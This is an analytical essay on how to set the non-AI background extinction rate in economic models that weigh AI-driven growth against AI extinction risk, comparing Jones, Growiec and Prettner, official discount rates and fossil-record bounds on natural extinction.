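# Setting the non-AI extinction rate in models of AI growth and risk

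## What a background extinction rate is and how it limits the value of the future

Growth-risk models are economic models that compare the possible benefits of advanced AI, chiefly faster growth and longer lives, with the chance that it ends humanity. They also need an assumption about how long humanity would last if people delayed or gave up AI, since a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid might still kill everyone. The background extinction rate, written h, is the yearly probability that causes other than AI kill every human being. Published figures for h range from less than one in 870,000 per year to about one in six per century, a gap of roughly 1,600-fold. The choice of h within this range determines the results of some models but has little effect on others, mostly because the models treat time differently.

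In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a benevolent planner who decides for everyone whether to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that beats people at every economically valuable task. The planner adds up human welfare over all future years on each path. If AI never takes over the main decisions, growth continues at about 1.75% a year, roughly its historical pace. If it does take over, growth could be roughly ten times as fast, but the AI might have the wrong goals and humanity might die out, at once or much later. The planner compares the totals to judge how much extinction risk the extra growth is worth.

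Growiec and Prettner say in a footnote that they leave out extinction risks unrelated to AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe a growing literature that similarly considers settings "where stagnation is perfectly safe", and object that stagnation is not safe if any risky technology already exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the same objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, using the example of a patient with severe heart disease who refuses a dangerous operation but still has the disease. A world that forgoes superintelligence likewise keeps some existential risk from other sources, and Bostrom expects that risk to rise as other powerful technologies arrive.

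The size of the remaining non-AI risk can reverse a recommendation about whether to delay superintelligence. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), delay tends to lower total risk if the danger from AI is large relative to all other dangers combined, and tends to raise it if the danger from AI is relatively small.

### From a yearly danger to an expected lifespan

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard, which is higher than the probability of extinction because humanity can die out only once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example from a model of AI regulation, in which a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or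 about 11%.

If the yearly hazard h is constant, the chance that humanity is still alive after t years is e^(−ht). If the hazard varies, the sum of the hazards up to year t replaces ht. The expected lifespan is the sum of these survival chances over all future years, which comes to 1/h. Bostrom does this calculation for individual people. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, so someone who kept that death rate forever would live about 1,400 years on average. The average is a little misleading because a few very long survivals pull it up. The chance of still being alive falls to 50% after about 0.69/h years and to 37% after 1/h years.

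Experts seldom state their views as yearly rates. They give a probability P for a whole century, and a modeller has to convert it. Surviving the century has probability 1 − P, which must equal e^(−100h), so

h = −ln(1 − P)/100.

If P is one in six, 1 − P is 5/6, its natural logarithm is −0.182, and h is 0.18% a year. Dividing P by 100 gives 0.167%, which is close enough here, but the error grows with P. When P is 50% per century, h is 0.69% a year, while dividing by 100 gives 0.5%.

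The length of the period is easier to get wrong. The best-known estimate of one in six comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 gave it as the risk over the next hundred years. Growiec and Prettner report it as a risk "by 2100". Over the 80 years from 2020 to 2100, one in six would mean 0.23% a year, a quarter more than the annual risk over Ord's hundred years.

Three values of h are enough to show how the published range affects a model. The low rate, 1 in 870,000 per year, is an upper bound on natural extinction risk that researchers estimated from how long humanity has survived. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite it in an earlier version of their paper. The middle rate is about 0.09% a year, and the high rate is about 0.18% a year, or one in six per century. Both rest on expert judgment. These rates imply expected lifespans of about 870,000, 1,100 and 550 years.

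The middle rate is slightly above the death rate of Bostrom's twenty-year-olds, so if it is right, humanity is about as likely to go extinct this year as a healthy young adult is to die. That risk is small for one person but very large for a species, because it never stops accumulating. At the low rate, humanity has a 99% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. At the middle rate the chance is about one in 8,000, and at the high rate about one in 80 million.

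### What discounting does to the gap

If a model counts welfare in every future year equally, and each year of human life is about as good as the next, the future is worth one year's welfare multiplied by 1/h. Ord's position is close to this. *The discount rate is not zero* reports that he would discount the future only by the "catastrophe rate", the combined risk from natural and human causes. Under this approach, moving from the high rate to the low one makes the future without AI about 1,600 times as valuable.

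Setting h to zero causes a different problem for such a planner. Growiec and Prettner note that, without discounting, a future in which humans never go extinct has infinite value, so the planner always prefers it to a future that ends at any date, however rich, because that future has finite value. A positive h makes both values finite, provided that yearly welfare does not grow too fast, so the planner can compare them.

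Most economic models also include pure time preference, ρ, the yearly rate at which they discount future welfare merely because it is later. Bostrom separates this from the practical reason for wanting good things early, which is that one may not be around to enjoy them later. A model with an explicit hazard rate h already accounts for that reason. It multiplies welfare t years from now by e^(−ρt) for time preference and by e^(−ht) for the probability that someone is still there to enjoy it. The combined weight is e^(−(ρ+h)t), which sums to 1/(ρ+h) over all future years. This sum is the effective horizon, the expected number of years that count in the model.

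So extinction risk and impatience have the same mathematical form. Growiec and Prettner build on this in an earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). It starts from an old result in economics that a constant risk of death is enough by itself to make a person discount the future exponentially. Other economists had derived the same form of discounting from the risk of extinction.

Since ρ and h simply add, the larger one dominates. The effective horizons, in years, are:

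| Pure time preference (ρ) | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate | Low-rate horizon ÷ high-rate horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 870,000 | 1,100 | 550 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 530 | 350 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 100 | 92 | 85 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 50 | 48 | 46 | 1.09 |
| 3% | 33 | 32 | 31 | 1.06 |

At a time preference of 2% a year, extinction rates that differ 1,600-fold produce estimates of the future's value that differ by only 9%. Discounting puts most of the value in the early years, before extinction has had much time to happen. Between 86% and 89% of the total falls within the next hundred years, whichever of the three rates is used. Even a time preference of 0.1% removes most of the gap, because 0.1% a year is already far larger than the low extinction rate.

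Growiec and Prettner therefore have a fair defence for leaving h out. They say that with positive discounting, a small constant background hazard would not change their results qualitatively, and the table supports this for ordinary values of ρ. However, the defence does not apply to a planner who follows Ord.

Which kind of planner to be is an ethical question, and the discount rates that economists use for other purposes don't settle it. Bostrom treats 3% as a medium rate. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh puts the usual range at 3 to 5% and thinks it sensible for comparing streams of income or consumption. Part of such a rate usually reflects the expectation that people will be richer later and so gain less from an extra dollar, which is no reason to care less about their lives. Leigh notes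 that applying 5% to lives would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to use a much lower ρ, and will then need to choose h carefully.

Two details can change which row of the table applies to a model. First, Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who cares about total welfare across all people, in which case population growth offsets time preference. With ρ at 2% and a population growing by 1% a year, the effective horizons are those in the 1% row. Second, Growiec and Prettner remark that a discount rate may reflect several motives at once, including the fear of human extinction. A modeller who borrows such a rate and then adds h counts the same danger twice.

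### Extinction, existential catastrophe and collapse

The formulas above treat h as the rate of an all-or-nothing event. Leigh's lecture does the same, with a survival term that equals 1 while humanity lives and 0 after extinction. Many of the published numbers that a modeller might use for h measure something else.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists two kinds besides extinction: a collapse of civilization from which people cannot recover, and a dystopia in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview that, for example, survivors of a ruined environment might live as foragers forever, or a totalitarian regime might gain permanent power over the whole world. Humanity could therefore suffer an existential catastrophe and still survive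 indefinitely (Effective Altruism Forum, *Existential catastrophe*).

Collapse means the loss of industrial civilization worldwide with some people surviving. If the survivors' descendants rebuild, welfare in the formula falls sharply and then recovers. If they never rebuild, nearly all the value in a growth-risk model is lost, even though the species survives. A modeller can allow for this with an effective background rate, which is the extinction rate plus the rate of collapses from which civilization never recovers. Adding every collapse to h would be a mistake, since it would treat a collapse lasting a century as permanent.

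People who know these definitions still confuse extinction with existential catastrophe. Ord's one in six covers every kind of existential catastrophe, and AI accounts for about ten of its nearly seventeen percentage points. Leigh's lecture defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, then gives Ord's figure as the odds of it. Growiec and Prettner do the same, although an earlier footnote in their paper defines existential risk correctly.

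Including the AI part in h distorts a growth-risk model the most. The model already has a separate term for the chance that AI kills everyone, and h describes the world in which people forgo or postpone AI. If h includes AI risk, the cautious path still carries the danger it was meant to avoid, and going ahead looks better than it should. The high rate is the same size as Ord's total, so it is best treated as an upper marker for h, not as Ord's estimate of extinction risk from other causes.

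### State risk and transition risk

Even an estimate that counts only extinctions and excludes AI may not work as a yearly rate, because not every risk accumulates over time. State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids: unless someone learns to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 because there is more time for one to happen. Transition risk is danger faced once, during a change from one condition to another, such as the first deployment of superintelligent AI. Taking twice as long to make the change does not generally double the risk.

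The distinction matters when someone proposes to wait, because waiting adds state risk every year and reduces transition risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that Bostrom then judged the state risks of the pre-AI world to be low relative to the one-off risk from AI, so he saw little benefit in fast progress in computer hardware. A higher h would weaken that argument.

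The distinction between state risks and transition risks only loosely matches the distinction between non-AI dangers and AI. The EA Forum entry says that natural risks are typically state risks and links human-made risks with transitions, but nuclear war is a human-made danger that builds up for as long as the weapons exist. A new biological technology could bring a single dangerous period with or without AI. AI can pose both kinds of risk. In Gan's model, training a stronger system carries a one-off hazard, and every month of running an existing system carries a further hazard, so slowing down leaves the first unchanged and adds to the second.

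Only state risk belongs in a constant h. A one-off danger might have a 10% chance of killing everyone this century. The conversion formula turns that into 0.105% a year, and a model that keeps applying this rate repeats the danger every century. The model would give humanity a 35% chance of surviving 1,000 years, but the true chance is 90% if nothing else threatens it.

The *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, put the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year, close to the middle rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, if this rate never changed, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century, which seems plausible if depressing, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which seems much too low. Part of its explanation is that some of the dangers are transitional. Even a well-founded probability of extinction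 in the coming century gives no information about the risk in the century after it.

### Choosing a rate

A modeller who wants an h that fits the formulas can work in this order:

1. Locate the rate in the model. It may apply only to the path without AI or also to the years after a successful launch, and part of it may already sit inside ρ.
2. Estimate its parts separately. Natural causes, nuclear war and pandemics call for different kinds of evidence.
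3. Remove AI from any estimate that covers all causes together, and convert what is left to a yearly rate over the period the expert had in mind.
4. Add the rate of collapses from which civilization never recovers, and leave out those that end in rebuilding.
5. Choose the path over time. A constant rate suits a lasting state risk, while a transition needs a one-off probability at the date when it happens.
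6. Compute the effect on the effective horizon, and from there on the tolerable AI risk, p*, which is the largest one-off probability of AI-caused extinction at which the model still favours going ahead.

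## Finding where the rate enters a model

Before arguing about the size of h, it helps to check whether h affects a given model's results. Three questions usually settle this. Does the model include any extinction risk from sources other than AI? If it seems not to, does the discount rate already include one? And does successful AI change that risk, or is the risk the same on every path? The best-known growth-risk models differ on these points, and in one of them h has no effect on the decision.

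### A model in which the rate cancels

The economist Charles Jones built that model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that others usually cite in its journal version, Jones (2024), considers an AI that people can leave running for as long as they like. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk δ. The only choice is T, the number of years before people switch it off. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and if it does, N people consume c₀e^(gT) each year forever. A constant stream of utility u, discounted at ρ, is worth u/ρ, so expected welfare is

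EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

Suppose people consider running the AI slightly longer. Per unit of extra time, the cost is a probability δ of losing everything, which comes to δ · (N/ρ) · u(c). The gain is that everyone's consumption rises by the fraction g. If u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption, that is worth g · (N/ρ) · c · u′(c). They should stop when the two are equal:

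δ · (N/ρ) · u(c*) = g · (N/ρ) · c* · u′(c*).

N/ρ appears on both sides and cancels. With v(c) defined as u(c)/(u′(c)c), what remains is

v(c*) = g/δ.

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life there is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption per person is around $40,000. As people get richer, v rises because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

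How fast it rises depends on the utility function. Jones uses a standard one, u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value and ū sets how good it is to be alive (death counts as zero). At γ = 1 the function is logarithmic and has no upper limit, but when γ is above 1, utility never exceeds ū, however high consumption rises.

With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the AI should run until v reaches 10. Under log utility that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, v equals 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 when c is 1.57. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4% risk of extinction. If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of life, so nobody should switch the AI on. Jones made up both values of δ to illustrate the trade-off.

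This set-up does not explicitly include non-AI extinction risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, points out that ρ could represent such a risk, since a constant extinction risk discounts the future just as impatience does. A modeller can therefore replace ρ with h, or add h to ρ so that the common factor becomes N/(ρ+h).

The extinction rate cancels out either way. For a planner with no time preference, the future is worth 1,600 times as much at the low rate as at the high one, yet at γ = 2 the AI runs for 4.5 years at both rates. A longer future increases the loss from extinction and the benefit of extra growth in the same proportion. Anyone who thinks Jones's simple result allows too much or too little risk will have to argue about v, γ, g or δ.

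But the cancellation holds only if the gains and losses arrive together and the economy doesn't grow without AI. Houlden drops both assumptions in a first extension, spreading the danger over time and letting consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. In a nearly logarithmic case with 10% AI growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

A second extension adds a six-month pause before launch, which lowers the yearly AI risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% but postpones growth of 30% a year. Discounting now matters directly because it reduces the value of growth that arrives later. Among the cases that Houlden tried, the pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was also low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. If part of ρ is really h, part of the loss from waiting comes from the chance that humanity dies out in the meantime,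 which Binder and Bostrom include in their own models of timing. Houlden also calculated ideal pause lengths, but reported in August 2025 that the code had stopped at local optima, so the published lengths are unreliable.

### How growth and longer lives bring the rate back

Jones's second model is closer to a real decision. Without AI, consumption grows at g₀ and people die at a yearly rate m₀. With AI, growth is faster and mortality may be lower, but there is a one-off chance at launch that everyone dies. The birth rate b is the same in both worlds. For γ above 1, total welfare works out as

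U(g, m) = N₀ū/(ρ−b+m) + [N₀c₀^(1−γ)/(1−γ)] · 1/(ρ−b+m+(γ−1)g).

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone lived at the ceiling ū. The second, which is negative, is the shortfall while people are still getting richer. The planner should launch if the one-off risk is below

p* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀)/U(g_AI, m_AI),

the tolerable AI risk, which Jones writes as δ*.

The planner discounts future years at a net rate of ρ−b+m, which is pure time preference (ρ) minus population growth (b−m). Jones sets ρ−b at 1% and m₀ at 1%, so this rate is 2%. Growth without AI is also 2%, and v is again 6.

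If AI raises growth to 10% and does nothing else, the tolerable risk is 35% in the nearly logarithmic case, 4.9% at γ = 2 and 1.9% at γ = 3. Even a singularity that made consumption infinite from the first day would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because utility has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly near it. Longer lives make far more difference. If AI also halves mortality, to 0.5% a year, the tolerable risk with 10% growth rises to 29% at γ = 2 and 26.5% at γ = 3. Jones says this is because mortality and extinction risk are in the same units, so diminishing returns to consumption don't apply.

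A constant h adds to the net discount rate on both paths, unless AI changes it. Putting the low, middle and high rates into Jones's formulas, with γ = 2, gives these values of p*:

| What AI brings | Net discount rate before h | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 2% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% growth, and h falls to zero | 2% | 4.9% | 9% | 13% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 2% without AI, 1.5% with it | 29% | 28% | 27% |
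| Singularity | 0 | 0.0008% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Singularity and half the mortality | 0.55% without AI, 0.05% with it | 91% | 79% | 70% |

In Jones's own calibration, h makes almost no difference as long as AI doesn't change it. It matters a great deal in the singularity case with a zero net rate, where the population is constant and the planner has no time preference. Jones shows that p* then falls to zero, because a planner with an endless future at stake will accept no risk, even for infinite consumption. A positive h keeps p* above zero by limiting how much future there is to lose. That limit is much looser when h is low, so p* is about 1,450 times higher at the top of the range for h than at the bottom.

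The effect runs in this direction because a world without AI also gets rich, growing at 2% a year, so AI's main benefit is getting there sooner. A planner who gives the distant future little weight, because of either impatience or a high h, will accept a larger risk for that benefit.

In the last row, h has the opposite effect. Halving mortality cuts the net discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which lengthens the horizon from about 180 years to 2,000. This longer horizon accounts for nearly all of the 91%, and a background danger makes it less likely that anyone will be alive in those extra centuries. The case is unusual because a fixed birth rate turns lower mortality into permanently faster population growth. In a simpler example from Jones, the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live. Total undiscounted welfare then doubles, so a planner would accept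 up to a 50% risk.

The same reasoning applies if AI reduces h instead of ordinary mortality. For a planner with no time preference, halving h doubles the expected future, which justifies a risk of up to 50% even without any gain in consumption. This holds whether h starts at the low rate or the high one. With ρ at 2%, halving the high rate lengthens the horizon by only 4%. Whether AI would reduce h therefore matters more than its starting value to a planner with no time preference, but hardly matters to one with ρ at 2%.

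Jones's planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, because either gives each person a 10% chance of dying. This assumption is questionable. As Jones acknowledges, many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would want lower cut-offs.

### Growiec and Prettner's missing hazard

Growiec and Prettner set aside non-AI extinction in a footnote, where they add that a small constant hazard m would eventually make extinction certain, after 1/m years on average. Near the end of the paper, they explain that including this hazard amounts to replacing ρ with ρ + m, and that their results still hold as long as the decision about AI does not affect m.

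Growiec and Prettner's results still apply when a background extinction rate is added, but in a different column of their tables. They report each result for time preference of 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5% a year, and a planner with 3% time preference and a 0.2% background rate is equivalent to one with 3.2% time preference.

The paper's preferred case sets ρ at 3%, AI-driven growth at 30% a year and curvature at 1.5 (the paper's θ, Jones's γ). In that case, the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28% at the moment AI takes over. One sentence in the paper gives this as 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion have 0.28%. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would go ahead only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly extinction risk rose with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never go ahead.

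Adding a background rate of 0.1% or 0.2% to their formulas changes the first two results as follows:

| Background rate | One-off risk, ρ = 3% | Earliest extinction date, ρ = 3% | One-off risk, ρ = 0.2% | Earliest extinction date, ρ = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280% | 196 years | 0.080% | 3,567 years |
| 0.1% a year | 0.281% | 190 years | 0.109% | 2,275 years |
| 0.2% a year | 0.281% | 184 years | 0.133% | 1,656 years |

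Adding a background extinction rate of 0.2% makes no noticeable difference when the discount rate is 3%. When the discount rate is 0.2%, it raises the acceptable one-off risk by two-thirds and more than halves the time before the planner would accept certain extinction. The dates change more than the acceptable risk because they are so far in the future. If humanity will probably be extinct in 3,500 years anyway, a guarantee that AI will not cause extinction before then is not worth much.

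Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. Their tables show this under log utility, where the acceptable risk with 30% growth is 88% at a time preference of 0.2% and 34% at 5%. The opposite holds in their preferred case, where lowering the time preference from 3% to 0.2% cuts the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. So whether the background rate h raises or lowers the acceptable risk depends on the utility function. Under log utility and a time preference of 0.2%, adding a background rate of 0.2% lowers the acceptable risk from 88% to 82%.

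These shifts are much smaller than the difference between the two papers. At a curvature of 2, Jones would accept a one-off risk of 4.9% for growth of 10%, while Growiec and Prettner would accept about 0.001%. Most of that gap comes from how they value life. Jones fits ū to American evidence that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, and their tables imply that a year of life today is worth roughly 430 years of consumption at a curvature of 1.5, and 47,000 at a curvature of 2. When results differ across models, it helps to check how each one values life before attributing the difference to h.

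Growiec and Prettner are undecided on the third question, whether AI changes the background danger. AI might design vaccines, enforce nuclear disarmament or help people settle other planets. It might also design pathogens or make nuclear escalation easier. They treat a reduction in the danger as equivalent to Jones's exercise with mortality. The two have the same form but differ in size. Jones removes half a percentage point a year, while the entire high rate is only 0.18 points, so eliminating h raises p* to at most 13% in the table above, while halving mortality raises it to at least 27%.

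They also argue that the background rate hardly matters compared with AI. In their view, humanity could expect to last a few hundred thousand years or more if it faced only natural causes, nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by one or two orders of magnitude, and AI without assured alignment would probably shorten it to decades. The first two estimates imply a lifespan of at least a few thousand years, so their own h lies below the middle rate. The comparison with AI is harder to accept, because in several of their cases AI is a one-off danger, while h applies every year. A 5% chance of extinction at launch equals the risk from about 28 years at the high rate, or 45,000 years at the low one. Whether h is negligible therefore depends on how long a period the planner cares about.

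### Spending to make AI safer

A related model takes the arrival of AI for granted. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, considers a person who divides income between consumption and safety, with a single extinction risk at the end of a period of about ten years. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1−s) = η · δ · βV/(u′(c)c).

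Here η is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1% increase in spending, δ is the size of the risk, and the last factor is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. The discount factor β accounts for the delay. Jones's cautious guesses for η, δ and the last factor are 0.01, 1% and 180, which multiply to 1.8%.

A fuller calibration assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Across 10 million simulations with other parameter values, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, although it is zero in a third of them, where the risk is low or hard to reduce.

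Jones notes that other existential risks could enter through β and would not matter much if they were small. β is 0.99 a year, or 0.904 over the decade. Including the highest of the three rates lowers the ten-year figure only to 0.888, and the best spending share falls from 15.8% to about 15.6%. The effect is small because Jones bases the value of life on the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use, rather than adding up future years, so h affects only the ten-year wait.

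That holds only if future generations get no weight, as in the main calculation. When Jones gives weight to as many future people as are alive today, the share rises to 29.5%. A planner who counted all future people equally would need to know how many to expect. With a constant population and 80-year lives, the high rate implies about seven more populations the size of today's, and the low rate implies about 11,000.

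### Extinction risk inside official discount rates

None of these papers breaks its discount rate into parts, and modellers often borrow theirs from governments. This way, h can enter a model twice, because economists have long used the chance of catastrophe to justify discounting.

The *Stern Review* is the clearest case of extinction risk entering a model through the discount rate. Stern held that it was wrong to count people's welfare for less merely because they live later, so the only reason left to discount it was that they might not exist. The review's extinction rate of 0.1% a year was therefore all of what other economists would call its pure time preference.

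The British government's discount rate combines the two motives. HM Treasury's current guidance, *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the Green Book on appraising public projects, sets the rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years. Of this, 2% reflects the expectation that people will be richer. A model with its own utility function already allows for that, so a modeller should leave the 2% out. The remaining 1.5% consists of 0.5% for pure time preference and 1% for "catastrophic risk", written L. The Treasury calls this 1.5% ρ, which is easy to misread because ρ means pure time preference alone in most growth-risk models. Houlden's discussion takes 2 to 4% as the range in which a planner would discount future welfare and cites the British 3.5% in support, although more than half of that figure is the allowance for rising incomes.

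The Treasury describes L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from natural disasters, with a small premium because projects tend to pay off most when people are already well off. L is not an estimate of extinction risk. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would give humanity an expected 100 years and a 63% chance of dying out within a century. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, finds that L mixes existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts.

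Freeman and Groom recommend keeping the 1% but justifying it entirely as a premium for the risk of projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy, so it would contain no extinction risk. They adjust separately for rare economic disasters, which lowers the discount rate by half a point because a safe future benefit is worth more to people whom a disaster has left poor. By contrast, h raises the rate because extinction would leave nobody to receive the benefit.

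A modeller who starts from one of these rates has to take out the catastrophe component before putting h in. The effective horizons, in years, show what happens otherwise:

| Borrowed rate | Low rate added on top | Low rate in place of the catastrophe component | High rate added on top | High rate in place of the catastrophe component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 0.1% (all extinction) | 1,000 | 870,000 | 350 | 550 |
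| Green Book, 1.5% (including L = 1%) | 67 | 200 | 59 | 147 |

The error is worst for people who believe that h is low. Someone who accepts the fossil evidence and adds 1 in 870,000 to Stern's 0.1% is in effect using Stern's estimate of extinction risk instead of their own, which removes all but about a thousandth of the future's value. The error is smaller with the Green Book because 0.5% of genuine time preference remains, but the horizon is still less than half as long as it should be.

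The opposite mistake is to treat a conventional ρ as entirely extinction risk and conclude that no separate h is needed. Houlden's reading is algebraically sound, but at a ρ of 2% it would mean an 86% chance that humanity dies out within a century from causes other than AI. If a paper gives a discount rate that large without explaining it, most of the rate must be impatience or something else, and h still has to come from evidence about the dangers themselves.

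## Estimating the natural part from humanity's record of survival

The natural part of h covers asteroids, volcanic eruptions, exploding stars and anything else that could have killed people before modern technology. The evidence for it is better than for any other part, although nobody can measure it directly, since humanity has never gone extinct. Adding up the risks from known natural hazards would leave out any hazard that nobody has discovered yet. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead estimates how high the total rate could be, given how long humanity has already survived. The low rate of 1 in 870,000 per year comes from this paper.

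Toby Ord summarized the argument in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of ending it in each century, the odds of it surviving this long would be about one in 500 million.

### How survival limits the rate

The full method assumes a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The chance of surviving T years is then e^(−μT), which for a high enough μ is so small that the rate is hard to believe.

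Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million per year, at which humanity would almost certainly have survived. By their looser standard, they reject any rate that makes the observed survival less than a tenth as likely as the baseline does. By their stricter one, they reject a rate only if it makes survival less than a millionth as likely. If L is the standard, the highest rate that passes is

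μ = −ln(L)/T.

For 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* and L = 1/10, this is 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 per year. For L = 1/1,000,000, it is 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000. Older starting points give tighter bounds:

| Starting point | Years survived | Upper bound, L = 1/10 | Upper bound, L = 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
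| *Homo sapiens*, fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The rate doesn't have to be exactly constant. If it varied, the same bounds apply to its average over the period.

The low rate depends on both the longest record and the looser standard. The genus is also a less direct guide than the species, because a genus survives as long as any of its species does. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* are extinct, but the genus *Homo* is still here. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas notes that comparing likelihoods in this way is only part of the reasoning. Someone who started out convinced that the rate was high could still believe in a rate above the bound after seeing the evidence.

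All the figures in the table are upper bounds. They rule out higher rates but give no reason to use the bound itself as an estimate. For example, survival for 2 million years is about eight times as likely at a rate of 1 in 10 million as at a rate of 1 in 870,000.

Choosing a single best estimate requires a further assumption. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses 1/(3n), a statistical formula for the rate of a failure that has not occurred in n years. It gives about 1 in 600,000 per year for 200,000 years, and would give 1 in 6 million per year for the whole history of the genus Homo. AlterNet reports Ord's estimate of natural existential risk as 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million per year.

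### Checking the bound against other species and known hazards

If the bounds are sound, similar species should not have died out much faster than the bounds allow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect estimates for mammals that range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly risk between 1 in 43 million and 1 in 560,000 for a single species. Brown University (2014) reported a normal rate of about 0.1 for species in general, or 1 in 10 million, from research combining several kinds of data.

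Humanity's closest relatives died out somewhat sooner than most mammal species. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate was constant, those lifespans imply yearly risks of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. *Homo sapiens* probably drove some of these species to extinction, so the natural risk to them may have been lower.

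These rates all fall within the bounds estimated from *Homo sapiens* alone. But the highest mammal estimate, 1 in 560,000, is above the low rate of 1 in 870,000, which is a reason not to treat the low rate as a strict upper limit.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also check how often the best-understood natural disasters happen:

| Event | Average interval in years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 |
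| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million |
| Volcanic eruption of at least 1,000 km³ | 17,000 or 1.1 million (two estimates) |
| Flood basalt (a vast, long-lasting outpouring of lava) | 32 million |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million |
| Mass extinction from any natural cause | 30 million |

The eruptions are the only events in the table that come close to the 1 in 14,000 bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the higher estimate of their frequency exceeds this bound, but that estimate, 1 in 17,000, is slightly below it. An eruption of this size probably wouldn't kill everyone. The largest of the past 2 million years happened at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers thought it had nearly wiped out humanity, but later excavations showed that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show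 no sign of a population crash at that time. Baum adds that recent climate modelling puts the cooling in the inhabited parts of Africa below 4°C, whereas an earlier study had estimated global cooling of 8 to 17°C.

The intervals also allow a rough bottom-up estimate. If every asteroid at least 5 km wide, every flood basalt, every nearby supernova and every nearby gamma-ray burst killed everyone, the combined extinction rate would be about 1 in 4.7 million per year, less than a fifth of the low rate. This estimate leaves out pandemics, the more common eruptions and undiscovered hazards, but it also pessimistically assumes that nobody survives any of the events it counts.

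Most of this evidence puts the natural rate between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in several million. With a time preference of 0.1% or more, the choice of rate within that range makes no practical difference.

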